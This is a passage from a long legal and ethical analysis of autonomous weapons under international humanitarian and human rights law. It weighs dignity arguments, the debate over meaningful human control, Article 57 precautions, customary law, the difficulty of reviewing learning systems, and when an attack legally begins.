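Christof Heyns, the former UN special rapporteur, thought that the moral quality of a decision to kill matters as well as its accuracy. Heyns (2017) first asks whether machines can follow the rules on distinction and proportionality, then argues that the debate must also consider the right to dignity. In his view, people must respect a person's dignity even when they may lawfully kill that person. This means that someone who can understand the value of that person's life must decide whether to take it, and a machine cannot understand this. He concludes that a weapon violates a person's dignity if it selects and kills them without a human decision about them, however accurate it is.

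Heyns described a person targeted by an autonomous weapon as "an object that has to be destroyed", with no chance, not even a futile one, to appeal to the enemy's humanity. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that justice depends on human reason and so cannot be left to an automated process. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that states and individuals have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless humans have determined that the force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case".

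Heyns looked for a legal basis in human rights law, which protects individuals against states in peace and, for the most part, in war. He read the right to life as including a right to a dignified life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a major human rights treaty, accepted this wider reading in its General Comment 36 of 2019, when Heyns was a member. The Committee said that weapons lacking "human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life, and that states should not put them into operation unless it is established that their use complies with that right and other international law. It did not find that every autonomous weapon violates human dignity.

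Human Rights Watch examines autonomous weapons under human rights law in its 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights*. It argues that the debate over these weapons has focused on international humanitarian law largely because governments have held the debate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The organisation calls for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and to require meaningful human control over all others.

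Heller's main objection to the dignity argument is that, if dignity requires someone to consider each victim as a person, much of modern warfare violates it. Heller notes that the crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet do not see the people they kill as individuals. Artillery crews fire back at guns located by radar without knowing who is standing beside them. In what the United States calls "signature strikes", drone operators have attacked groups of men whose behaviour matched certain patterns but whose names nobody knew. Soldiers also use "barrage fire", which fills an area with shells without aiming at a particular target.

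Having a human decide also does not guarantee respect for the victim. Heller quotes a drone pilot who compared killing people to "squashing an ant" and then going for pizza. One anecdote does not show how drone crews usually feel. Heller adds that they suffer less post-traumatic stress than soldiers in close combat, but this is weak evidence of indifference, since a person can take a killing seriously without becoming ill. Still, the anecdote exposes a gap in the argument, because requiring human approval puts someone in a position to recognize the victim's humanity but does not ensure that they do.

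Victims often cannot know whether a person or a machine selected them, because an incoming missile looks the same either way. Heller also cites the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh's suggestion that some people might prefer to be killed by a machine. Someone who pleads with a human attacker may suffer further anguish on seeing that the attacker could show pity but will not.

Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, give critics of autonomous weapons a better answer to the comparison with older methods. They place the weapons in a long history of systematic killing and argue that they dehumanize both the people who use them and the people they target. On this view, the resemblance to signature strikes is a reason to worry about signature strikes. This position is consistent, but if the same wrong occurs when a human approves a strike on an unknown man because of a pattern in surveillance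 data, then the absence of a human decision cannot be what makes autonomous weapons distinctively wrong.

Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, argues that people who want a ban on grounds of dignity disagree about what dignity is. They also have not agreed on a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that always conflicts with dignity. Zając (2020) interprets the debate as partly about moral rights of combatants that existing humanitarian law does not contain. On that view, the dignity argument would be more a case for new law than an interpretation of existing law.

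The argument is hardest to defend if the machines save lives. Suppose that soldiers would kill 10,000 civilians in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill 1,000. Some defenders of the dignity argument would still forbid the weapons, accepting 9,000 more deaths so that a human makes each decision. Heyns did not always go so far. As Heller notes, Heyns wrote in 2013 that there might even be an obligation to use machines if they could comply with the law better than the human alternatives. That view is hard to reconcile with the claim that a human must make a new decision for every attack, even when the machine is more accurate.

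In Heyns and Asaro's version, the argument requires a human to approve the target whenever the target is a person. Supervision would not be enough, because if a strike goes ahead only because nobody objected, no one has made a fresh decision to take a life. The argument also supports the ban Human Rights Watch wants on weapons that select people as targets by themselves, but it gives much less support to a rule for all weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, accept that dignity requires moral agents to make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. But they consider a complete prohibition on autonomous targeting too strict, because it would also rule out defences that shoot down incoming projectiles in places with little risk to civilians.

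### The freedom not to shoot

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. The law allowed the shot, but Orwell held back partly because a man holding up his trousers looked to him like "a fellow-creature" rather than a "Fascist". The philosopher Michael Walzer later used the story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, and it is central to the newest of these arguments.

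Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may follow the laws of war as well as soldiers do, or better. Their objection concerns what happens when a weapon follows those laws perfectly. It can be set out as follows:

1. International humanitarian law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to do so.
2. A human who controls a weapon can therefore decline to use lawful force, whether out of compassion, on principle or on a whim.
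3. This freedom is part of human dignity. It lets soldiers remain more than instruments of the war, and lets the people they target believe that their fate is not yet sealed. It also belongs to the humanitarian spirit of the law, which treats violence as a regrettable exception.
4. An autonomous weapon that no human can stop removes this freedom during the attack. It produces a predetermined outcome and may apply force to the full extent that the law allows.
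5. Using such weapons without meaningful human control therefore conflicts with dignity and with the spirit of the law, even if the weapons break no specific rule.

Shany and Shereshevsky's argument differs from the usual one about compassion because it emphasizes choice. Critics of the usual argument point out that soldiers also feel anger, fear and hatred, which can lead them to kill unlawfully. Shany and Shereshevsky consider compassion important, but their argument rests on a person's freedom to refuse, whatever the motive, and does not require soldiers to be kinder than machines. They therefore avoid the difficulty of weighing good emotions against bad ones, but it becomes less clear why the freedom is so valuable. A soldier who refuses to shoot on a whim spares a life, but being at the mercy of someone's whims may not do much for the dignity of the person spared.

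The fourth premise is also open to doubt. Commanders decide where an autonomous weapon will search, for how long and for what, and they can decide not to launch it. They need not send it against every lawful target. The outcome is also not predetermined in a way that would let anyone predict it, because the person who launches the weapon usually does not know what it will hit. The weapon removes only the chance that a human will see a particular person at the moment of attack and hold back. That is a real loss, since Orwell's decision depended on a detail that no commander could have foreseen. But a soldier who fires a long-range missile loses the same chance once the missile can no longer be stopped.

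Engineers might also program the weapon to show restraint, for example by not attacking soldiers who are bathing or half dressed. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that such a weapon would weaken their argument, especially the part based on the law's permissive structure. They think the effect on the part about human agency is less clear, because a programmed act of mercy still follows a script. They also see few signs that states plan to build such weapons.

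Shany and Shereshevsky require much less oversight than their criticism might suggest, and far less than Noel Sharkey does. They define meaningful human control as a human operator's ability to intervene in the actual targeting decision at some point during the engagement, which an operator can do "in, or on" the loop. They therefore accept supervision as well as target approval, and object only to relying on the activation decision alone.

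Shany and Shereshevsky are equally lenient about software that recommends targets to a human. An officer who always follows the recommendations can still formally refuse them, and they consider this enough to preserve agency. They compare the officer to soldiers under heavy pressure from superiors and comrades, whom the law still holds responsible for their crimes. The comparison supports the claim that the officer has a choice, but it does not show that this choice gives the target much protection. In the valley, a supervisor with fifteen seconds and a blurred picture of the lorry is formally free to spare its driver, but the driver is hardly more likely to survive than if nobody were watching. Shany and Shereshevsky do not deny that deference to software can be dangerous, but they treat it as a separate problem of accuracy and verification.

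The moral argument is hard to turn into law. Shany and Shereshevsky find no specific rule of international humanitarian law that requires meaningful human control. They consider the Martens clause, a treaty provision more than a century old that invokes "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience where no specific rule applies. But they warn that if humanitarian lawyers derive new limits from the broad principle of humanity, military lawyers may derive new permissions from the equally broad principle of military necessity.

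Shany and Shereshevsky consider human rights law a firmer basis. When two bodies of law conflict, lawyers usually give priority to the more specialized one, which in combat is normally humanitarian law. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that humanitarian law does not address how autonomous weapons affect dignity, just as it barely covers data protection, so human rights law can fill the gap. They rely partly on General Comment 36, which the Human Rights Committee adopted while Shany was a member. They admit that states may not accept this reasoning, that human rights law has almost never governed decisions about targets in combat, and that the Comment leaves open the questions it raises. They would prefer states to write new rules specifically for these weapons.

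They also do not support an absolute ban. Other considerations could override their argument, particularly if autonomous weapons dramatically outperformed human operators and considerably reduced suffering. They would place the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, and they suggest the legal review of new weapons as the natural place to meet it. Allowing exceptions makes their position easier to defend than an absolute ban, which could require accepting 10,000 deaths where autonomous weapons would cause 1,000. But they do not specify how large the improvement must be, so a state whose weapon reduced civilian deaths by a tenth would not know whether it had met the standard.

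## Why do others hold that the law does not require a human decision?

Shany and Shereshevsky found no specific rule of international humanitarian law that requires meaningful human control. Other lawyers think the absence of such a rule means that the law does not require a human decision. In their view, the law limits whom an attack may harm and sets how much care attackers must take, but does not specify who or what performs each step. They therefore consider an attack lawful if the munition strikes only lawful targets and the people who launched it took every feasible precaution, even if nobody chose the particular target.

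In the moderate version of this position, people still make all the legal judgments, but they may make them before launch, by choosing the target profile, search area and time limit. In the stronger version, a machine may do the legal analysis itself if it does it well enough. Only the stronger version directly conflicts with the argument that commanders cannot delegate legal judgments to a weapon.

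### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), then at the US Naval War College, make the moderate case in reply to Human Rights Watch, which had called for a ban the year before. They accuse critics of confusing rules about weapons with rules about their use. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops, whereas a rifle is a lawful weapon that can be used unlawfully, for example to shoot a prisoner. Evidence that an autonomous weapon would mistake civilians for soldiers in a town is therefore an argument against using it there, but not necessarily against the weapon itself.

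A weapon is unlawful in itself if it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, if its users cannot aim it at a specific military objective, or if they cannot control its effects. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that autonomy alone does not give a weapon any of these features. The rule on suffering concerns what a weapon does to the people it hits, not how it finds them. They illustrate the rule on aiming with the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War. These were too inaccurate to hit a military objective in a city reliably, so launching them at cities was unlawful, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert.

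By the same reasoning, a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians can still be lawful where there are no civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher give the examples of an attack on tanks in a remote desert and one launched from warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. A weapon designed to attack people in cities would be unlawful in itself unless it could distinguish soldiers from civilians. Even a weapon used in the desert needs limits on where it can go, and arguably on how long it can operate, because few places stay empty of civilians.

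Where civilians may be present, their conditions for lawful use are demanding:

1. The user must switch on any sensor that would help the weapon tell civilians from lawful targets.
2. If another source, such as a reconnaissance drone, would measurably improve identification, the user must employ it where feasible.
3. The user may not choose the autonomous weapon if an available human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm, with the same chance of success and no significant risk to its operator.
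4. A person must judge that the expected civilian harm is not excessive.
5. The weapon must hold fire whenever a reasonable attacker with the same information would do so.

The third condition can also favour autonomous weapons. If an autonomous weapon would cause less civilian harm than the alternatives, a ban on it would leave commanders free to use the more harmful alternatives.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet in advance. Armed forces already estimate civilian harm from a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside, and Schmitt and Thurnher think a machine could do the same. But the proportionality test also requires somebody to weigh that harm against the military advantage. They suggest that a person could set a limit on civilian harm beforehand. In intense fighting, for example, it would generally be reasonable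 to accept one civilian death for the destruction of an enemy tank, and the weapon would not fire if the expected deaths exceeded that number. Later software might raise the limit for a concentration of tanks, or for a tank heading towards the front. They acknowledge that nobody had developed such software.

This kind of ceiling suits a single strike better than a series. Suppose a commander launches ten munitions at ten tanks and sets a ceiling of one civilian death for each munition. All ten could stay within their limit and still kill ten civilians, although the tenth tank may matter little once the other nine are destroyed. The commander could set a limit for the whole group, but the munitions would then have to share information during the attack.

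Schmitt and Thurnher recognize that such judgments go out of date. They hold that the decisive moment is when a commander orders the weapon into battle, and that the commander must understand its physical limits and programmed values. The longer the weapon then operates without adjustment, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. A two-hour patrol over the valley might be reasonable if the crew had watched the road that morning, but unreasonable if they had last watched it three days earlier, because the villagers' movements could have changed. If taken seriously, this condition rules out many of the long searches over wide areas that make autonomous weapons attractive.

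They also doubt that a human decision offers much protection. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close to two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, misidentified them as Iraqi and shot them down. These cases show that people can make mistakes even with correct data or a close view, but not that a machine acting alone would have recognized the airliner as civilian, which takes more than a correct altitude reading. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the whole comparison between humans and autonomous weapons, which rests on the claim that the weapons will reach unprecedented accuracy.

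### Acting earlier under Article 57

The moderate version relies on the words "those who plan or decide upon an attack" in Article 57. The Swiss international lawyer Marco Sassòli, whom Sari cites on this point, takes these words to mean that those people must make the relevant assessments before the attack, rather than individual combatants at the moment of engagement. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, likewise argues that planners can take the required precautions in advance when the surroundings are suitable. On this reading, officers who launch an autonomous weapon still have these duties and perform them by deciding what it may attack, where and for how long.

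The Protocol's drafting history gives this reading some support. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, recounts that the Swiss delegation, joined by several others, complained that the wording could burden junior soldiers with duties that belonged to high command. But most delegations wanted a single provision that would cover every situation, including close combat led by junior officers. Jensen concludes that the duties extend through the whole chain of command. However, the delegates were arguing about which people should bear the duties, so their debate is weak evidence on whether a machine could perform them.

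Jensen borrows an example from Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting. A pilot sets out to bomb an enemy position that a targeting cell, including a lawyer, has already reviewed. Cloud hides the target, so the pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance. The pilot never sees the target or conducts a legal analysis, yet such attacks are routine. The example shows that the person who releases a weapon need not judge its target. It applies less well to a munition that finds its own target, because the targeting cell had reviewed the specific position that the pilot bombed. Sari argues that verification must extend to the particular object attacked.

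Tim McFarland, an expert on the law of autonomous weapons, questions whether these weapons take decisions away from people. In *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog that does not represent the organisation's position, he argues that an autonomous weapon is a computer running instructions that people wrote. Operators exercise control partly through that software, so the weapon does not take control from them. In his view, the commander therefore chooses between a human decision made live during the attack and one that people defined earlier and encoded in software. Some operators might still select individual targets, while others would make broader decisions, closer to setting a policy, and leave the software to apply them.

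This argument corrects the loose claim that machines "decide" to kill, but it establishes little by itself. A pressure mine also follows human instructions, since somebody chose the weight that sets it off, but few people would call that adequate control over whom it kills. The control may also belong to the wrong person. An engineer who wrote the recognition software five years ago influenced the strike on the lorry but knew nothing about the valley or the houses.

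McFarland argues that meaningful human control requires whatever human or technical measures will make the operation comply with the commander's intent, the law and ethics. Some operations may need a great deal of direct human involvement, and others none after launch. McFarland also accepts that dignity or public conscience might justify a minimum level of human involvement, but would treat that as a separate requirement rather than as part of control.

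### Must a person perform the analysis?

Jensen takes the argument further, finding that each clause of Article 57 describes an analysis that somebody must complete, but none requires human judgment. For instance, the duty to choose weapons that minimize civilian harm applies in the same way to swords, bombers and robots. Lawyers usually test proportionality by asking what a reasonable military commander would have done, but Jensen cites Masahiro Kurosaki's argument that this standard grew out of the law's history and could be adapted to machines. Jensen therefore concludes that the law should require the "best application possible", not merely the best that humans can achieve.

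Jensen's standard would exclude many weapons for now. An autonomous weapon would have to be able to call off an attack when circumstances change and to choose the least dangerous of several equivalent objectives. Jensen admits that this choice inherently requires judgment. The munition that dives on the lorry without assessing the radar on the empty ridge as an alternative fails the second requirement, unless the crew had dealt with the problem before launch.

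The weak point in this argument is the inference that a machine may do the judging because the text does not mention human judgment. Article 57 mentions planners and deciders, and when its drafters wrote it in the 1970s, those could only be people. Jensen lists autonomous weapons among those who execute attacks and bear responsibility for precautions, which is hard to reconcile with the provisional agreement among governments that machines do not bear legal obligations. Schmitt and Thurnher avoid this problem because they expect humans to keep making the subjective judgments unless artificial intelligence changes radically.

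The drafting history also complicates the idea that only results matter. Sari recounts that the ICRC proposed that attackers "shall ensure" that they had duly identified their targets as military objectives. Britain called this absolute duty unrealistic, and Belgium distinguished a duty to use certain means from a duty to achieve a result. The conference settled on a duty to do everything feasible. An attacker can therefore make an honest mistake without breaking the rule, and can break it by taking too little care even if the target turns out to be a military objective.

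An army therefore cannot defend an autonomous strike solely by showing that the weapon hit a lawful target. It must also show that the people involved did everything feasible to verify the target. If the munition over the valley has a working camera and data link, and an operator could look at the lorry for a minute without losing it or endangering anyone, that check seems feasible. By the same reasoning, a submarine hunter has no duty to surface and ask for approval if doing so would reveal its position. So even if Article 57 does not require a human decision in general, it may still require one in many particular attacks.

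Trumbull (2020), a US State Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Autonomous Weapons* that existing law can regulate weapons with significant degrees of autonomy through the interpretation of its fundamental principles. According to The Regulatory Review's *Autonomous Weapons Under International Humanitarian Law*, the argument is that the law is flexible enough to cover these weapons even though they blur the distinction between human and machine. The law does have this flexibility, because words such as "feasible" and "excessive" can apply to technology that its drafters never imagined. But two armies can apply those words to the same munition and disagree about whether somebody must watch it, so Trumbull's argument does not show that the law already gives users of these weapons clear instructions.

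### Is meaningful human control customary law?

A requirement of human control could exist in customary international law even if no treaty contained it. Customary law arises when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law obliges them to, not merely out of habit, caution or good policy. In a 1969 case about the North Sea continental shelf, the International Court of Justice required practice to be extensive and virtually uniform, and to reflect a sense of legal obligation.

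The same court applied this test to nuclear weapons in 1996. No state had used one in war since 1945, but the court declined to infer a customary ban because states were deeply divided over whether this restraint expressed a legal conviction. Similarly, an army may keep human operators in charge of its drones because it distrusts the software or fears hitting its own troops. That practice would support a customary rule only if the army believed the law required it.

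Some statements do express the belief that the law requires human control. ESIL's *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, a post on the 2018 talks in Geneva, argues that human control is inherent in the law on the use of force and that people must make legal judgments in real time. It quotes the African Group, which told the meeting that human control was not a matter of goodwill but "a legal standard" that states should fully obey. Jensen reports that Greece and Germany also thought the law required some human control over selecting and engaging targets.

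Other governments have been more reserved. Britain told the same forum in 2019 that direct human involvement in every detailed action might be neither practical nor desirable, and that safeguards throughout a weapon's life provided control. The United States has treated human control as a means of obeying the law, not as an end in itself. HCSS's *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch think tank, observes that states have critically examined "meaningful human control" as a new term. They would have less reason to do so if they already regarded it as binding.

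In *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, also from 2020, Jensen reviews the positions of states and concludes that, because they have not reached a consensus, the law does not currently require a human to select and engage targets. This is a strong argument about customary law, and state practice is not uniform either. Israel has had the Harpy since the early 1990s, and many navies use the Phalanx, which completes an engagement without operator input. Even if crews usually supervise the Phalanx, that would support at most a customary duty to supervise, and the Harpy would still be an exception.

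Jensen's conclusion is weaker as an argument about treaties. Disagreement can prevent a new customary rule from forming, but it does not remove an obligation set out in Article 57. If the article, properly interpreted, requires a person to judge each target, states that have joined the Protocol must comply even if some of them read it differently. A lack of consensus about the article's meaning does not show that Jensen's reading is correct.

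Opinion may have moved since 2020. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) says the dominant position among states, international organisations, campaign groups and commentators is that humans must retain supervision. But campaigners and commentators do not make customary law, and a government can say "must" because it wants a new treaty. Better evidence would be a military manual that presents human control as an existing legal duty, a state that abandons a weapon because it lacks such control, or a protest that another state's attack was unlawful solely because it lacked human control. States would also have to agree roughly on what the duty requires. Using the same terms does not establish a rule as long as some states mean target approval, others supervision and others good programming.

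### Can a machine have doubts?

Under Additional Protocol I, a person is presumed to be a civilian "in case of doubt", and a similar presumption covers objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. These rules are the basis of an objection associated with Damian Copeland, whose book *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) analyses the duty to review new weapons. Doubt is ordinarily a state of mind. Someone who doubts that a man is a fighter may sense that something is wrong without being able to name it, and may then look again. A machine that calculates a 70% match with its target profile does not consider whether the profile itself is misleading. If the rules require doubt in the human sense, a weapon that selects targets alone cannot apply them.

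Schmitt and Thurnher reply that doubt bars an attack only when it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate, and they think engineers could approximate that threshold. Detecting a child-sized figure would sharply lower the calculated probability that the target was a combatant, while detecting a weapon being fired would raise it. A commander would decide in advance how much doubt to accept, and the machine would only apply that limit, holding fire when the doubt exceeded it. The machine could even wait until someone shot at it, since it has no life to protect.

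This answers the objection in principle, but somebody still has to choose the limit. Sari's survey of official positions finds little agreement. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol requires attackers to seek more information even if their doubt is slight. British guidance refers to "substantial doubt", while Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief in good faith. Sari considers any fixed threshold a mistake, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the danger of a wrong identification. Schmitt has since co-written work that supports this view. It suits human judgment but makes the programmer's task harder, because the right limit may change from one target to the next.

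A machine's confidence can also mislead a commander who does not know the surroundings. Suppose 1,000 lorries use the roads in a search area and 20 of them carry radars. The software recognizes 90% of the radar lorries and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 18 radar lorries and 49 ordinary ones, so nearly three quarters of the lorries it flags will be ordinary. In a military convoy where half the lorries carry radars, about 95% of those flagged by the same software would carry them. The acceptable setting therefore depends on where and when the weapon is used, which supports Schmitt and Thurnher's insistence that a commander must approve the weapon for particular surroundings.

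The difficulty increases if the weapon keeps learning after activation. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* notes that such a weapon may change its behaviour without human input, making it less certain that it will identify targets correctly. The commander would then have doubts at launch about a weapon that might behave differently by the time it strikes.

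### Checking a weapon that nobody can explain

If the law requires compliance but not a human decision, someone must still be able to tell whether a weapon complies, which is difficult with systems that learn. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, describes two techniques that might one day replace human judgment in targeting. Deep learning extracts useful patterns from raw data through large networks of simple calculations. Reinforcement learning improves by trial and error, as when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. Both can find solutions that no human would have specified, which makes the system's behaviour hard to predict or explain.

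The ICRC (2026) warns that opacity may make some of these weapons unlawful in themselves. If a weapon can change how it functions after activation, and its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, the user lacks control over its effects and the weapon may be indiscriminate by nature. Schmitt and Thurnher also consider a weapon unlawful if nobody can control its effects, so their own test may rule out part of the technology they defend.

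Hua replies that a weapon can be predictable without being explainable. Under a test Hua adopts from the military lawyer Alan Schuller, the law requires no further human control during deployment if it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with humanitarian law. A doctor may similarly prescribe a drug because trials show that it works, even if nobody fully understands why. Hua would also require designers to make compliance as predictable as possible, for instance by programming the weapon to minimize civilian harm. Such programming would help only with harm the weapon can detect, and its sensors may miss a family sheltering in a cellar.

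Predictability also requires a great deal of testing. If a weapon completes 300 independent trials without an unlawful strike, a statistician can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 1%. At that rate, a thousand strikes could include ten unlawful ones. This estimate holds only if the trials resemble combat, and an enemy will try to make combat differ from them. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a symposium exercise in which an adversary used deception to evade autonomous targeting. Such deception creates a dilemma for defenders of these weapons, because forces need to modify the weapons quickly to counter it but also have to review the modifications.

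A reader commenting on McFarland's post objected that programmers cannot control a machine that goes on to learn things they did not anticipate. The reply was that developers would have to restrict the range of behaviour the weapon could learn and verify that everything within that range was acceptable. It left open whether lawyers should review each significant new behaviour or the learning process itself. An army could also switch learning off before deployment and review every update, though this would slow adaptation.

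Much therefore depends on the weapons review that Article 36 of the Protocol requires. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) describes this requirement as one of the few rules of humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war. The review can expose a weapon that mistakes buses for troop carriers. But as Schmitt and Thurnher point out, it does not normally assess proportionality, because that depends on who is near the target and how much the target matters at the time. Investigators also cannot settle proportionality afterwards by counting the dead. If an attacker reasonably expected five civilian deaths and fifteen people died, the attack was lawful so long as five would not have been excessive. With an autonomous weapon, investigators must examine what was expected by the person who launched it or last adjusted its settings.

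## Must the legal judgment be complete when the weapon is activated?

A crew that activates an autonomous weapon does not know which object it will strike. In the valley example, the radar on the lorry was silent at launch and may have been miles from the houses. Lawyers who agree that people bear the legal duties in an attack still disagree about whether a crew can finish the legal work before launch. If it can, later supervision only guards against mistakes and surprises. Otherwise, someone or something has to finish that work after launch.

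A 2021 report by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, treats time as one of four dimensions of the legal debate, along with the people involved, the content of the rules and the places where they apply. Sari notes that the report left open how far ahead people may make the required assessments, how long an assessment stays valid after activation, and whether anyone must keep it current. The ICRC's position paper and Sari's 2026 paper on target selection give conflicting answers.

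### When an attack begins and how much it includes

Most of the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This definition is easy to apply to a rifle shot, because the decision, the act and the effect are moments apart. It is harder to apply to a loitering munition, where they may be hours apart, or to a weapon that can strike several times, whose strikes could count as one attack or many.

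According to the ICRC, each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object is a separate attack, and that attack begins at activation. If a weapon destroys three radars, its user has carried out three attacks, all of which began when the user activated it. Oddly, an attack on a radar can therefore begin before any person or sensor has found it.

Others place the start of the attack later. Sari reports that the SIPRI authors considered three possible moments: when the user activates the weapon, when the weapon identifies a potential target, and when it selects that target for the use of force. Diego Mauri chooses the moment when the weapon releases force against a selected target. Jonathan Kwik, who has written a book on the lawful use of these weapons, traces much of the dispute about their legality to disagreement over how much counts as one attack. On the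 narrowest reading, every firing is a separate attack, which Kwik thinks would essentially rule out autonomous weapons.

The point at which an attack begins affects which duties apply when the facts change. The duty not to launch a disproportionate attack applies before it begins, and the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful one applies afterwards. Suppose a minibus parks beside the radar an hour after launch. If the attack began at activation, the crew must call it off if they learn of the minibus. If the attack has not yet begun, the crew are still planning it and need an up-to-date assessment before it starts, so they have a stronger reason to keep looking. The ICRC's position has a similar result, because it also requires attackers to keep collecting information during the attack where feasible.

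The extent of an attack matters most for proportionality. Australia, France, Germany, Britain and several other states hold that attackers should assess the military advantage of the attack "as a whole" rather than of its isolated parts. Suppose an air force sends ten munitions against the radars of one air-defence network to open a corridor for its bombers. The seventh radar may be worth little by itself, but the corridor may stay closed until it is destroyed. The ICRC accepts that the air force may judge each strike in light of the wider attack, provided that the strikes are related in this way and the attack is a finite event with defined limits. If a weapon instead spends a week striking any army lorry it finds in a province, the strikes have no such unifying purpose, so the value of each lorry must justify the civilian harm expected from striking it. Without this limit, an army could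 call a whole campaign one attack and weigh a great many civilian deaths against the value of winning the war.

What Article 36's demand for control over "individual attacks" would require also depends on what counts as one attack. It would require one human decision for a two-hour patrol if the whole patrol is a single attack, but control over the strike on each radar if each strike is a separate attack.

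### The ICRC's assessment of every possible strike

The ICRC holds that only humans may judge whether an attack is lawful. Since an autonomous weapon by definition needs no human intervention after activation, the ICRC concludes that humans can make this judgment only before activation. They do not yet know the target, so they must assess every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, whatever triggers the strike. They must also allow for all relevant, reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike.

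The middle step of this argument leaves out the possibility that a weapon that needs no human intervention may still allow it. By the ICRC's own account, almost all existing weapons of this kind other than mines do. A supervisor who clearly understands the situation could assess a particular strike after activation and stop it. The argument is therefore strongest for weapons that nobody can watch or recall.

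The ICRC also draws an analogy with mines. Under Amended Protocol II, the 1996 agreement on mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, several rules that normally govern attacks apply as soon as someone lays a mine. The people who lay it make the last human decision, so duties that began only with the explosion would come too late to protect anyone.

This is a good reason for imposing duties at activation, but it is weaker evidence of what the general law already requires. States wrote these provisions specifically for mines, which may suggest that they did not think the ordinary meaning of "attack" was enough. The analogy also makes loitering munitions look easier to control than they are. People who lay a mine know exactly where it will explode, so they can fence off and monitor the place, as the Protocol requires in some circumstances. A crew that launches a loitering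 munition to search for a radar does not yet know where it will strike, so it cannot take the same precautions.

Sari rejects the comparison for another reason. A mine reacts passively to whatever disturbs it, whereas a weapon like the Harpy searches for objects and compares them with stored profiles. This difference may justify treating the two differently in a definition of autonomous weapons, but the problem of timing remains, because in both cases the user acts before knowing the target.

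The ICRC's test is manageable only if few outcomes are possible, so the organisation would limit how autonomous weapons are used. First, a target's legal status must be likely to stay the same between activation and strike, which is true of a warship but not of a hotel that houses troops for a few nights. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and ban their use against people, whose status can change within seconds.

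Limits on place and duration follow because the facts are more likely to change with each additional hour or kilometre. Suppose a crew sees an empty lay-by at launch, and suppose civilian vehicles stop there at random, once every four hours on average. The chance that at least one vehicle stops there is about 4% within ten minutes and 39% within two hours. If the search area contains five such lay-bys with independent traffic, the chance that a vehicle stops at one or more of them within two hours is about 92%. The crew could hardly call such an arrival unforeseeable after a long search over a wide area.

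The ICRC would also limit the number of strikes and allow these weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It wants users to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralize itself. A 1907 treaty provides a precedent, since it required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

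Under this approach, activating a weapon can be unlawful before it hits anything. The ICRC gives the example of a user who activates a weapon against a type of troop carrier in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. That is an indiscriminate attack, and so is activating the weapon without knowing what else might trigger it. The user has broken the law even if the weapon happens to hit only troop carriers. Commanders therefore have a clear question to answer while they can still decide not to launch.

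But the ICRC also says that users must "ensure" that every possible strike complies. Taken literally, this resembles the absolute duty to ensure correct identification that the ICRC proposed in the 1970s and that states replaced with a duty to do everything feasible. No commander can guarantee that a sensor will never misread an object. The ICRC makes the test less severe by referring to reasonably foreseeable changes, and the test is more convincing if it requires careful prediction rather than a guarantee.

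The ICRC holds that the user must complete a full assessment by activation and then respond to new information where feasible. It says that instructions issued in advance "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions", because attackers have a continuing duty to cancel or suspend unlawful attacks.

### Sari's four parts of verification

Sari argues that a full assessment at activation is impossible, because one part of target verification cannot happen until the weapon has found its target. Article 57 describes verification as if it were one task, but Sari divides it into four:

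1. **Gathering information.** The attacker collects evidence about the possible target and its surroundings, for example from a reconnaissance aircraft or an intercepted radar signal.
2. **Assessing its reliability.** The attacker considers how far to trust that evidence. The signal may be weak, the photograph may be a week old, or the enemy may have planted a decoy.
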